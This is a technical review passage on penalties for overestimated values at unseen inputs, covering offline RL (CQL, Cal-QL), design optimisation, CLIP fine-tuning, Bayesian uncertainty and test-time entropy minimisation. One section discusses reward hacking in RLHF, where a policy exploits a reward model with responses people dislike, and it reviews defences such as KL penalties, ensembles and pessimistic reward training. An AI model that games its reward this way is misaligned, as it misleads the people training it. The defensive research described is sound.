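Suppose the record contains action A in 90% of visits and action B in 10%, while the policy chooses B 90% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the value of A is 0.09 above its target and the value of B is 0.8 below. The average value over the policy's choices is 0.71 too low.

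Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this average is a lower bound on the policy's true value at every recorded state if λ is large enough to outweigh the sampling error in the data. With more data per state, λ can be smaller, and without sampling error any positive λ is enough. The value of a single action can still be too high, as it is for A in the example. Removing the upward push gives a lower bound for every action, but a looser one. The average in the example would then be 0.81 too low.

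The proof assumes that every action occurs in the record. If B never occurred, π_β would be zero for B and no squared error would apply to it, so its value could fall without limit if the values were stored in a table. In a network, only the parameters that B shares with recorded actions would keep its value from doing so. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear models and to some networks that behave like linear models, but leave deep networks in general to future work. When the policy changes during training, the guarantee also requires the policy to change slowly.

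Implementations usually replace the average over the policy's actions with a soft maximum, log Σₐ exp Q(s, a). This pushes each action's value down in proportion to exp Q(s, a). If three actions have values 0, 0 and 3, the third receives 91% of the downward push, so the penalty concentrates on the actions that a value-maximising policy would choose.

An alternative is to train several Q-networks and use the lowest value they predict. Kumar and colleagues compared both approaches on records from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The table shows the predicted value minus the true value. A policy constraint keeps the learned policy close to the recorded one.

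| Recorded behaviour | CQL | CQL without the upward push | Lowest of 20 networks | Policy constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert policies | −43 | −151 | +24,050 | +66 |
| Mixture of policies | −11 | −23 | +2,470 | +1,399 |
| Medium policy | −7 | −157 | +885,000 | +4 |

Only the two versions of CQL gave lower bounds. Taking the lowest of 20 value estimates still produced huge overestimates, which supports the paper's argument that offline reinforcement learning needs more accurate uncertainty estimates than existing methods provide.

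CQL's effect on performance depended on the data. In tests on simulated robots, scores were scaled so that an expert gets about 100. CQL roughly matched earlier methods when a single policy had produced the data. When the data mixed random and expert behaviour, CQL scored 91.1 on a two-legged walker, compared with 2.7 for the best earlier method. It also scored 15.8 in one of the largest mazes, where every earlier method scored zero. But simply imitating the recorded behaviour sometimes worked better. On one task in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen, imitation scored 56.9 and the better version of CQL scored 40.3.

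### Inputs found by gradient ascent

CQL penalises actions that a policy would choose. In design problems, an optimiser searches over the inputs directly. For example, a laboratory may have measured the brightness of many fluorescent proteins and want a brighter one. A network f can learn to predict brightness from the protein sequence, and gradient ascent can then alter a sequence to raise the prediction. This search often ends at a sequence whose brightness the network overestimates.

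Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, use the same kind of search to find the inputs to penalise. At each training step, they start from recorded designs x and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network to get new designs x̃. They then update the network to reduce

$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde{x})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\big]\Big)+\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]$$

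This lowers the predictions at the designs the search finds, raises them at the recorded designs, and fits the measured values y. Without the increase at the recorded designs, the network could also underestimate familiar designs. The final search starts from the best recorded design and again takes 50 steps, so that it stays in the region where the penalty was applied.

If λ is too small, overestimates remain, but if it is too large, every new design looks worse than the recorded ones and the search cannot leave the dataset. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust λ during training so that the average prediction at the new designs exceeds the average at the recorded designs by no more than a fixed margin. After scaling the measured values to a common range, they use one margin for all continuous problems and another for all discrete ones.

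With a large enough λ, the average prediction at the designs found by the search provably does not exceed their average true value. The proof assumes that there is a limit on how fast the true function can change between nearby designs, and that the network can change faster than this. Without the second assumption, the network could not fall below the true function a short distance from a recorded design. The proof also approximates the network as linear in its parameters during training. The bound applies to an average, so the network may still overestimate the value of individual designs.

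The experiments covered seven design problems, including the design of proteins, DNA sequences, superconductors and robots. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score was the true value of the best one. The average normalised score was 0.985 with the penalty, 0.750 for gradient ascent on an ordinary network and 0.852 for gradient ascent on the mean of an ensemble. The penalised model was best, or within one standard deviation of the best, on four problems. A method that uses a generative model to keep designs realistic also did this on four, but averaged only 0.745.

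The penalty was most useful where an ordinary search failed badly. For the body of a simulated four-legged robot, the best design from the ordinary search scored 0.293, although the dataset already contained one that scored 0.565. On a DNA-binding problem, the penalised search scored lower than the ordinary one, 0.945 against 0.977. Each search was scored only on the best of its 128 designs, which suits a laboratory that can test them all but gives little information about the typical design.

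### When the values fall too low

A low estimate does no harm if the agent only compares it with other low estimates, but it can mislead the agent once some estimates are corrected using true rewards. Suppose the best action has a true value of 0.8, but conservative training has pushed its estimate down to 0.1. When the agent begins to act, it tries a poor action with a true value of 0.3 and corrects that action's estimate to 0.3. The poor action now looks better than the best one, so the policy switches to it.

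In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) observed this pattern in a simulated robot that learned from camera images to pick up an object. After offline training with CQL, the average Q-value was far below the true return. When online training began, the Q-values rose sharply and the success rate fell. The success rate recovered as the Q-values reached the range of the true returns, so the robot used much of its new experience to regain skill it had already learned offline.

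They describe the trade-off by dividing the policy's shortfall into two parts. Let V* be the value of the best possible policy, V^π the value of the current policy, and max Q the highest estimated value. Then

$$V^*-V^{\pi}=\big(V^*-\max Q\big)+\big(\max Q-V^{\pi}\big)$$

Conservative training keeps the second bracket small by preventing overestimates, but very low Q-values make the first bracket large.

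Their remedy, Cal-QL, stops the downward push at a reference value V_ref(s), the return of the recorded policy from state s. The penalty becomes

$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V_{\text{ref}}(s)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

Once Q(s, a) falls below V_ref(s), lowering it further does not reduce the penalty. If the recorded policy earned 0.5 in the example above, the best action's estimate would stay at about 0.5 or higher and still rank above the poor action's 0.3. The reference value can come directly from the recorded rewards, so it needs no new data. Nakamoto and colleagues call values above this floor "calibrated", which is a much weaker property than matching the true returns.

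The evaluation of the method covered 11 simulated tasks. The scores below are averages out of 100. Regret is the average shortfall during online training, and its worst possible value is 1.

| Method | Score before online training | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, with the penalty removed for online training | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

CQL and Cal-QL gave similar policies before online training, so Cal-QL's floor on values mattered mainly afterwards. On a task with a robotic hand and a pen, the score fell from 55 to 13 during online training with CQL and rose from 79 to 99 with Cal-QL. Removing the penalty when online training began made the average result worse, so ordinary training was not enough to correct the low starting values.

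The results also depended on how varied the data were. In a maze with varied data, CQL and Cal-QL performed similarly and the floor almost never applied. When every recorded journey in the maze went from the same start to the same goal, CQL's values were much too low, and its performance fell at the start of online training and did not recover. This is consistent with the formula for the tabular case, in which the downward push grows as recorded examples of an action become rarer, so the distortion is greatest where there are the fewest data to correct it.

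### Staying close to a pretrained model

The floor in Cal-QL depends on the state, but it limits errors in only one direction. If a pretrained model already gives useful predictions on unseen inputs, a penalty can keep the new model's outputs from moving far above or below the pretrained model's. As with pulling linear predictions towards zero, the result depends on how accurate the reference is. In the linear example with w₂ = 2, pulling the outputs towards a reference model with coefficients 1 and 1.9 would give an error of 0.05 on the unseen inputs, compared with 15.25 for pulling them towards zero.

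CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, is a suitable reference. It can classify an image without labelled examples by comparing the image with the names of the classes. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, raises its accuracy on similar photographs but often lowers it on paintings and sketches of the same objects.

Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, try to prevent this loss with a penalty on the squared distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned model f and those of the pretrained model f₀:

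$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big\lVert f(\tilde{x}_j)-f_0(\tilde{x}_j)\big\rVert^2$$

They assume that no images from the shifted population are available, so the penalised inputs are randomly altered copies of the training images. A second penalty, the consistency term, measures the KL divergence between the model's predictions for each training image and for its altered copy. Neither penalty uses the labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three versions of CLIP.

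| Version and test images | Pretrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 63.3 | 76.2 | 79.0 |
| ViT-B/32, shifted | 49.8 | 45.4 | 52.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| ViT-B/16, shifted | 59.4 | 54.1 | 63.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 59.8 | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| ResNet-50, shifted | 43.6 | 41.6 | 46.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the shifted images in all three versions, and the penalties more than recovered the loss without lowering ImageNet accuracy. With ViT-B/32, the distance penalty alone restored the pretrained model's accuracy on shifted images, while the consistency term alone reached only 48.5%. Using both gave the best result, so staying close to the reference explains only part of the improvement.

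A second test used photographs of wild animals from camera locations absent from the training data. Accuracy was 72.5% with both penalties, compared with 60.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 68.9% for a method that keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. The pretrained ViT-B/32 model identified only 12.9% of the photographs correctly, so preserving its correct predictions cannot account for much of the gain. The consistency term may account for more, since it does not depend on the pretrained model's outputs.

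### Reward models for language models

The same problem of overestimates arises when developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The language model, here called the policy, then learns to produce responses with high scores. Because the reward model was trained on only a limited set of responses, the policy can find others that score highly but that people would dislike, which researchers call reward hacking.

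The usual safeguard leaves the reward model unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the policy and a reference policy, often the language model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty discourages all departures from the reference, including good ones.

Another approach penalises disagreement between several reward models on the policy's own responses. Suppose three models score one response 1, 1 and 7, and all score another 2.5. The first response has the higher mean, 3, but its variance is 8. Subtracting a tenth of the variance lowers its score to 2.2, below the second response's 2.5. Using the lowest score also ranks the second response higher, by 2.5 to 1. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes both rules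 and warns that using the lowest score can be too conservative and reduce performance.

These rules change the reward the policy receives but do not train the reward models to agree or disagree. They also cannot detect an error that all the models share. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), earlier studies found that ensembles slow reward hacking without preventing it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) similarly argues that, under most methods that modify only the reward model, the policy can keep exploiting that model's weaknesses as training continues.

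The closest counterpart to CQL for language models is pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), from Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They start with a reward model trained on human preferences. At each step, a base policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the current reward model selects the one with the highest score. Training then lowers the average score of these selected responses relative to responses from a reference policy, while still fitting the human preferences. The reward model r minimises

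$$V_r(\pi_{\text{best of }n})-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,L_D(r)$$

where V_r is the average score of a policy's responses and L_D is the loss on the preference data. Since β multiplies the loss on labelled data, a smaller β means a stronger penalty. PET penalises the difference between two scores because the preference data determine only differences: adding 10 to every score would leave the predicted preferences unchanged.

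Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of online posts. When the policy wrote several summaries and the reward model chose one, the chosen summary beat the human-written one in 32.0% of cases with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with PET, still less than half. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on the pessimistic reward without any KL penalty. It moved far from the dataset's responses, yet performed about as well as or better than several leading methods. On film reviews, where the true reward was known, it earned significantly more true reward than the alternatives.

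Like the engineer's excellent but unfamiliar design, the selected response may really be the best one, and only the preference data can keep PET from lowering its score. Accordingly, choosing the best of n responses with PET is theoretically guaranteed to work about as well as using any other reward model, provided the preference data cover the responses that the other model would select.

Adversarial training also targets responses that the reward model overestimates. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* uses reinforcement learning to find such responses and adds them to the reward model's training data. On two sets of prompts in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), a language model judge preferred policies trained with adversarially trained reward models to those trained with the ordinary one. The preferred policies also tended to stay closer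 to the reference policy, which the paper interprets as a sign of less reward hacking. That sign may be unreliable, since PET's policy moved far from the dataset's responses and still performed well.

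## The case for leaving unseen inputs out of training

A penalty on unseen inputs makes sense only if the inputs contain information about their labels, or about how uncertain a model should be. A common assumption in Bayesian statistics is that they contain neither, so the correct uncertainty at an unseen input follows from the prior and the labelled examples alone. Neural networks only approximate this ideal, so researchers who leave unseen inputs out of training need models whose uncertainty increases with distance from the labelled examples without a penalty.

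### The independence argument

Let θ be the parameters of p(y | x), which relate labels to inputs, and let μ be the parameters of p(x), which determine how often each input occurs. Seeger (2000), in *Input-dependent Regularization of Conditional Density Models*, starts from the standard assumption that θ and μ are independent a priori, so that p(θ, μ) = p(θ)p(μ). Write X and Y for the labelled inputs and their labels, and U for the unlabelled inputs. Bayes' rule then gives

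$$p(\theta\mid X,Y,U)\;\propto\;p(Y\mid X,\theta)\,p(\theta)\int p(X,U\mid\mu)\,p(\mu)\,d\mu$$

The integral does not contain θ. It multiplies the probability of every θ by the same number and so cancels, which leaves

$$p(\theta\mid X,Y,U)=p(\theta\mid X,Y)$$

The posterior over θ stays the same however many unlabelled inputs are added, and even exact knowledge of μ would not change it. Seeger assumes that labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, but the result also holds under covariate shift if θ is independent of both input distributions.

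For example, suppose two decision boundaries, A and B, fit the labelled examples equally well and have equal prior probability. The unlabelled inputs form two clusters. A passes through the gap between them, and B cuts through one of them. Under independence, each boundary keeps a probability of 50%, because neither makes the observed inputs more likely. Someone who accepts the cluster assumption rejects independence. If they are 90% sure that the boundary lies in a gap, wherever the gap turns out to be, the unlabelled inputs raise their probability for A to 90%.

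With such a prior, the posterior becomes

$$p(\theta\mid X,Y,U)\;\propto\;p(Y\mid X,\theta)\int p(\theta\mid\mu)\,p(\mu\mid X,U)\,d\mu$$

and the unlabelled inputs now matter through μ. Seeger calls this input-dependent regularisation. The output penalty for linear regression is an example, since its equivalent prior depends on the unseen inputs. Anyone who justifies a penalty in this way is claiming that the distribution of inputs is informative about the labels.

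That claim is sometimes well founded. Seeger questions whether a prior should penalise abrupt changes in a function equally everywhere, including where inputs almost never occur. He also discusses co-training, which uses two views of each example, such as the text of a web page and of the links that point to it. If either view alone determines the label, an unlabelled page rules out any pair of classifiers, one per view, that disagree on it. In an extreme case, the unlabelled data reveal the exact distribution of inputs in each class, and only the names of the classes remain unknown. Three classes can be named in six ways, and a few labels are enough to identify the right one.

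The same prior can do harm. Suppose the true boundary is B, whose probability the unlabelled inputs have lowered from 50% to 10%. If each new label near the disputed boundaries is four times as likely under B as under A, two labels raise B's probability to 64%. But if the prior had given the gap a probability of 100%, no number of labels could correct it. Seeger warns against such rigid constraints and notes that the harm usually grows with the amount of unlabelled data. In *A Taxonomy for Semi-Supervised Learning Methods* (2009), he adds that these failures also occur unexpectedly in practice.

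Chan and colleagues accept the independence argument for exact Bayesian inference. They defend transductive dropout by arguing that exact inference is generally intractable for neural networks and that the usual approximations become unreliable under covariate shift. Ordinary variational inference does not solve this by itself, because it also ignores the unlabelled inputs.

A penalty that raises the variance at target inputs does not measure how far the approximate posterior is from the exact one. There is a reasonable argument for using target inputs, since an approximation cannot match the exact posterior everywhere and it helps to know where accuracy matters most. The alternative to using them is to build a model that extrapolates its uncertainty better from the labelled data.

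### Returning to a preset variance

A deep ensemble is the simplest alternative, but training does not require its members to disagree at unfamiliar inputs. In *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) note that the members are correlated and that it is unclear how much this biases the uncertainty. They instead design a variance output that returns to a preset level η far from the data, as a Gaussian process's variance does with a common type of kernel.

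Their model represents the labelled inputs by a set of centres. A clustering algorithm chooses the initial positions of the centres, and training then adjusts them. Let δ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest centre, and σ_θ²(x) the variance that an ordinary network predicts. The model reports

$$\hat\sigma^2(x)=\big(1-\nu(\delta(x))\big)\,\sigma_\theta^2(x)+\nu(\delta(x))\,\eta$$

where the weight on the preset variance is approximately

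$$\nu(\delta)=\frac{1}{1+1000\,e^{-\delta/\gamma}}$$

This weight is about 0.001 at a centre, reaches one half at a distance of about 6.9γ, and approaches 1 beyond that. γ therefore sets how far from the data the change happens.

The table shows the formula's results for the earlier example, where the labelled inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the network extrapolates a falling noise variance beyond them. The nearest centre is at 1, and γ and η both equal 1.

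| Input | Network's own variance | Weight on η | Reported variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The formula corrects the variance at 10, but at 4 the reported variance is still lower than anywhere in the labelled data. A smaller γ would narrow the range where the model is overconfident, but training sets γ from labelled inputs. Most of these lie near a centre, so they provide little information about how fast the uncertainty should grow beyond the data.

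Detlefsen and colleagues also train on batches of neighbouring examples, because one isolated example is not enough to estimate both a mean and a variance. They update the mean and variance networks separately and predict a distribution over variances instead of one value.

In an artificial test with 500 labelled points, the noise grew with the input. The test compared six models, including a Gaussian process, dropout and a deep ensemble. Only the proposed model followed the growing noise, avoided underestimating it within the data, and gave a high variance outside the data. A second test used more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, so the variance for each day of the year was known. The proposed model estimated this variance most accurately, with the ensemble and the Gaussian process close behind.

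The model assigned the highest or joint-highest probability to the test labels on 10 of 13 public regression datasets, and it beat the deep ensemble on 11. All the neural networks had similar errors in their mean predictions, so the improvement came mainly from the predicted variances.

But these benchmarks only weakly support the extrapolation formula. When Detlefsen and colleagues tested the four changes separately on four of the datasets, the neighbouring batches and the distribution over variances helped most. The standard benchmarks are not designed to test inputs far from the training data. The best evidence for the formula therefore comes from artificial examples, including a generative model whose variance was low near the data and high elsewhere.

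The formula also relies on straight-line distance, which often becomes uninformative when inputs have many dimensions, as images do. Detlefsen and colleagues suggest learning a better measure of distance. Distance-aware layers apply a related idea inside the network. They limit how close together the network can map different inputs, so that an output layer such as a Gaussian process can use distances between features to set the variance.

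Without such a restriction, a classifier may discard the information that identifies an unfamiliar input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, because training had not required the network to tell them apart. A detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Preserving the distances between inputs could reduce this overlap, but only if those distances reflect the difference between a cat and a dog.

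### Weights that depend on the input

Bayesian neural networks, ensembles and networks with ordinary dropout use the same distribution over weights for every input. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (Haq, 2026) makes this distribution depend on the input. At each layer, a small auxiliary network takes either the original input or the previous layer's output and returns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight in that layer. The model samples the weights repeatedly, and the spread of the resulting predictions gives the epistemic uncertainty.

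Training minimises the squared error on the labelled examples plus a penalty on the KL divergence between the distribution of the weights and a standard normal distribution. The squared error favours a narrow distribution that gives accurate predictions, and the KL penalty favours a standard deviation of 1. Both terms apply only at labelled inputs. Away from the data, the variance depends on how the auxiliary networks extrapolate, so it may or may not rise.

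Haq tested the method on three one-variable functions and three small public datasets. For the public datasets, the models trained on data between the 20th and 80th percentiles of one input variable and made predictions outside that range as well.

Haq reports the average squared error of individual sampled predictions, which equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the predictive variance. A model with a very large variance will therefore appear to have similarly large errors even if its mean prediction is accurate. The table below compares a deep ensemble with the version of FDN in which each layer uses the previous layer's output, after subtracting the variance from the reported errors. Each number is the increase in error or variance from familiar to shifted inputs, and for a calibrated model the two increases would be about equal.

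| Task | Ensemble: variance | Ensemble: squared error | FDN: variance | FDN: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step function | 2.6 | 8.7 | 6,306.7 | 222.7 |
| Sine wave | 1.0 | 0.1 | 3,170.0 | 192.4 |
| Quadratic function | 0.5 | 305.7 | 2,547.3 | 963.3 |
| Aerofoil noise | 0.0 | 0.8 | 28.5 | 0.3 |
| Power plant output | 0.00 | 0.07 | 2.13 | 0.69 |
| Heating of buildings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.8 | −0.6 |

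The ensemble's variance rose too little on four of the six tasks, most clearly on the quadratic function. FDN's variance rose too much on all six. On the aerofoil data, Haq scaled the training labels to have a variance of 1, so FDN's increase of 28.5 corresponds to a standard deviation more than five times that of the labels. Intervals that wide would almost always contain the true value but would be of little use to an engineer.

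Haq also reports a score that measures both the accuracy and the calibration of predictive distributions. FDN's score worsened less than the ensemble's on only two tasks, the quadratic function and the heating of buildings. The comparison favoured FDN in that each of the ensemble's ten members trained for only a tenth as many passes through the data. All the models had only about 1,000 parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger networks.

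### Overconfidence under shift

The ensemble's small increases in variance fit an older concern about methods that train only on labelled data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) presented a large benchmark of Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods, measuring accuracy and calibration on classification problems as the data shifted. Chan and colleagues cite it as evidence that approximations such as dropout can give reliable uncertainty on familiar data but be miscalibrated on shifted data.

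This is a serious practical objection, because a user who checks calibration only on familiar data may not notice the problem. But it does not refute the independence argument, which concerns exact inference with a suitable prior, or show that a penalty on unseen inputs would improve calibration. Detlefsen and colleagues' formula is one way to prevent the variance from staying low far from the data, but its benefit on real shifted data has not yet been shown.

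### Directions the training data leave open

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) argues that even high-quality Bayesian averaging can fail under covariate shift, because the training data leave some directions in the space of weights unconstrained. This failure is harder to attribute to a poor approximation.

Linear regression shows how such directions arise. Suppose each coefficient has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance r², the label noise has variance σ², and the second-moment matrix of the n training inputs is diagonal with entries sᵢ. The posterior variance of coefficient i is then

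$$\frac{1}{1/r^2+n s_i/\sigma^2}$$

If input variable i is zero in every training example, sᵢ is zero and the posterior variance of its coefficient stays at r², however large n becomes. A single model fitted with weight decay would set this coefficient to zero, whereas Bayesian averaging keeps the whole range of values that the prior allows.

In a linear model this does not change the average prediction, because positive and negative values of the coefficient cancel. The variance rises, as it should, at inputs where the variable is not zero. In a neural network, the values need not cancel. Suppose a hidden unit outputs its total input if this is positive and zero otherwise. Nine pixels are black, with value zero, in every training image, and the unit's weights on them have independent standard normal priors. On a shifted image, camera noise gives all nine pixels the value 1, and the remaining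 pixels contribute −1. If the weights on the nine pixels were zero, the unit would output zero. Under the posterior, the nine pixels together add a random amount with a standard deviation of 3, and the unit's average output becomes 0.76. Across many hidden units, such changes can alter the predictions as well as their uncertainty.

A different prior can prevent this by giving weights a small variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary, so that irrelevant new pixels have little effect. Such a prior depends on the distribution of the training inputs, so θ and μ are no longer strictly independent, but it still requires no unseen inputs. It also assumes that the new variation is irrelevant to the label, which is sensible for camera noise. If the nine pixels instead show a new symptom in a medical scan, the symptom will have little effect on the prediction and the model will remain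 confident, much like the penalised linear model whose true second coefficient was 2.

### More training data and fewer detected outliers

The posterior can also become too narrow to identify outliers. In the formula above, the posterior variance shrinks towards zero as n grows whenever sᵢ is greater than zero. With r² and σ² equal to 1 and sᵢ equal to 0.01, the variance is 0.5 after 100 examples and about 0.01 after 10,000. At an input where this variable equals 2, its contribution to the predictive variance falls from 2 to 0.04, although the input is just as unusual.

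Li and colleagues observed a similar effect in an image classifier. They took features from a network trained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They then used a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior over that layer's weights with a Gaussian. As the amount of training data grew, the posterior narrowed and the model's uncertainty became less useful for detecting outliers. The model's performance approached that of a model with a single fitted set of weights.

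They conclude that epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's parameters, and so about which known label to choose, whereas an outlier detector has to determine whether an input belongs to any known class. Unlimited data from the known classes would eliminate epistemic uncertainty, but inputs from other classes could still arrive.

This is a strong argument against using epistemic uncertainty alone to detect semantic shift. It is weaker under covariate shift, where one of the known labels is still correct. More training data should then make the model more confident, as long as the relation it has learned also holds at the new inputs.

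The narrowing also depends on the type of model. A last layer with fixed features has a limited number of weights, so examples in one region can determine its predictions everywhere. By contrast, in a Gaussian process whose kernel weakens with distance, even unlimited data at one input hardly reduce the variance at a distant one. Similarly, in Detlefsen and colleagues' formula, adding examples around the existing centres does not bring a distant input closer to them.

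Neither model helps when an outlier's features match those of a known class, as they did for the dogs and cats. Larger networks learn more varied features, but this solves only part of the problem. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of ImageNet photographs and of similar photographs from other classes, to tell the two apart. Even with features from the largest network they tested, which was pretrained on images from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95. An ordinary detector, which has no examples of the outliers, did worse.

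## Does lower entropy on shifted inputs mean better predictions?

Grandvalet and Bengio minimised entropy alongside a loss on labelled examples, which limited the damage when the cluster assumption was false. Test-time adaptation lacks this safeguard because it keeps adjusting a trained network on the inputs it receives in use, without labels. Low entropy is a plausible substitute for labels, since classifiers usually make fewer mistakes where their predictions have low entropy. Experiments since 2020, mostly on degraded photographs, show that minimising entropy often improves accuracy at first but can later destroy it.

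### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced *Tent*, the method that most later work builds on. They observed that on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and that stronger corruption raised both entropy and loss. Tent therefore adjusts the network to lower the average entropy of its predictions on each batch of test images.

The adjustment takes place in the normalisation layers. Such a layer standardises each feature x with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

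$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

A network with batch normalisation normally normalises its activations at test time with the mean μ and standard deviation σ from training. Tent discards these and computes new ones from each test batch. It then takes one gradient step on the scale γ and shift β to reduce the entropy of the network's predictions. γ and β make up less than 1% of the parameters, and the rest stay fixed. The network makes its predictions for a batch before this step, so each update affects only later batches.

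Tent keeps the general objective's penalty R but drops the loss on labelled data, so only the parameters it leaves fixed preserve what the network learned from labels. Wang and colleagues note that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the most probable class. They rely on parameters shared across a batch to prevent this, but the whole batch can still collapse to one class.

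In early tests, Tent reduced errors on corrupted images. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Tent's error rate on it was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing μ and σ alone and 47.4% for the best method that changed the original training. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar benchmark with smaller images, the error rate at the highest severity was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% after recomputing μ and σ alone, and 14.3% with Tent.

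Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C therefore came from the new statistics, which involve no entropy penalty. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) found the same in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, which covered all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Tent raised average accuracy by 13.29 percentage points, and new statistics alone raised it by 12.17. Each of the methods they tested also lowered accuracy in six or seven combinations, mainly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus. The unadapted network already classified at least 90% of those images correctly, so there was little room for improvement. New statistics alone lowered accuracy in nearly the same combinations, so the entropy penalty was probably not the main cause of these drops.

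The entropy penalty failed more seriously in one of Wang and colleagues' own tests. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. A method that also used the labelled training data had an error of 38.7%. Tent did help a network trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, cutting its error from 18.2% to 10.0%.

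### Accuracy over long runs

Wang and colleagues restarted Tent from the original network for each type of corruption, but a deployed system would have to keep adapting as conditions change. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a benchmark to test this. Each run has 7.5 million images, and one corruption gradually changes into another. They chose the severities so that an unadapted network's accuracy stays about constant throughout a run, at 34%, 17% or 2%. A fall in accuracy therefore reflects the adaptation rather than harder images.

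The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The "short run" column comes from an older benchmark that is a tenth as long and presents the 15 corruptions one after another.

| Method | Short run | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
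| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA minimises entropy like Tent, but skips images whose predictions are very uncertain or similar to the average of earlier predictions. EATA adds a penalty that keeps the parameters near their original values. RDumb is ETA, except that it restores the original network after every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images.

Comparing ETA with RDumb isolates the effect of the resets, which raised average accuracy on the medium runs from 1.1% to 38.9%. ETA had looked safe on the short benchmark, so a short test can miss the problem. RDumb also beat new statistics alone by 3 to 11 points on the long runs, so entropy minimisation helps as long as it does not continue for too long.

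Resets work because the gains come early. On individual corruptions, ETA reached its highest accuracy after about 12,500 images and then declined more slowly than it had risen. The exact interval between resets made little difference. On a separate set of corruptions, accuracy stayed between 46.0% and 46.7% for intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps. But resetting does not always help. With one of nine network architectures, RDumb scored 8.0% on the hard runs, compared with 9.3% for the unadapted network.

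The size of the problem also matters. Tent did not collapse on CIFAR-10-C even after 100 million images. Guha Majumdar and Saha also saw no collapse over 256 consecutive batches, but they used the same dataset, so their result is only weak evidence that larger tasks would avoid collapse.

### How training can pass through the right answer

To explain the rise and fall, Press and colleagues built a classifier with two input features. The two classes are Gaussian clusters centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The model standardises the features, multiplies each by a scale parameter and adds them up with fixed weights. Adaptation can change only the two scales, and changing their ratio rotates the model's decision boundary.

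The simulated shift rotates the clusters by 20 degrees and adds noise, mostly in a direction that carries little information about the class. When this noise has a variance of 4, entropy minimisation reaches an accurate direction and stays there. When the variance is 25, it also reaches an accurate direction but then moves past it towards the noisy one, and entropy keeps falling while accuracy drops.

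Minimising entropy alone can favour a useless feature over a predictive one if the useless feature varies more. As a simplified example, suppose one feature is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a second is pure noise with a standard deviation of 5. A model that uses the first feature as its score gives the correct class a probability of 0.73, so it is always right and its entropy is 0.58. A model that uses the second feature is right only half the time, but its average entropy is 0.24 because its scores are usually far from zero.

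Larger scales also lower the entropy, so the model's parameters keep growing. Press and colleagues found the same growth in a full-sized network, but it became visible only after accuracy had fallen. Penalising large parameters is therefore not enough to prevent the failure.

### Mixed shifts, small batches and changing labels

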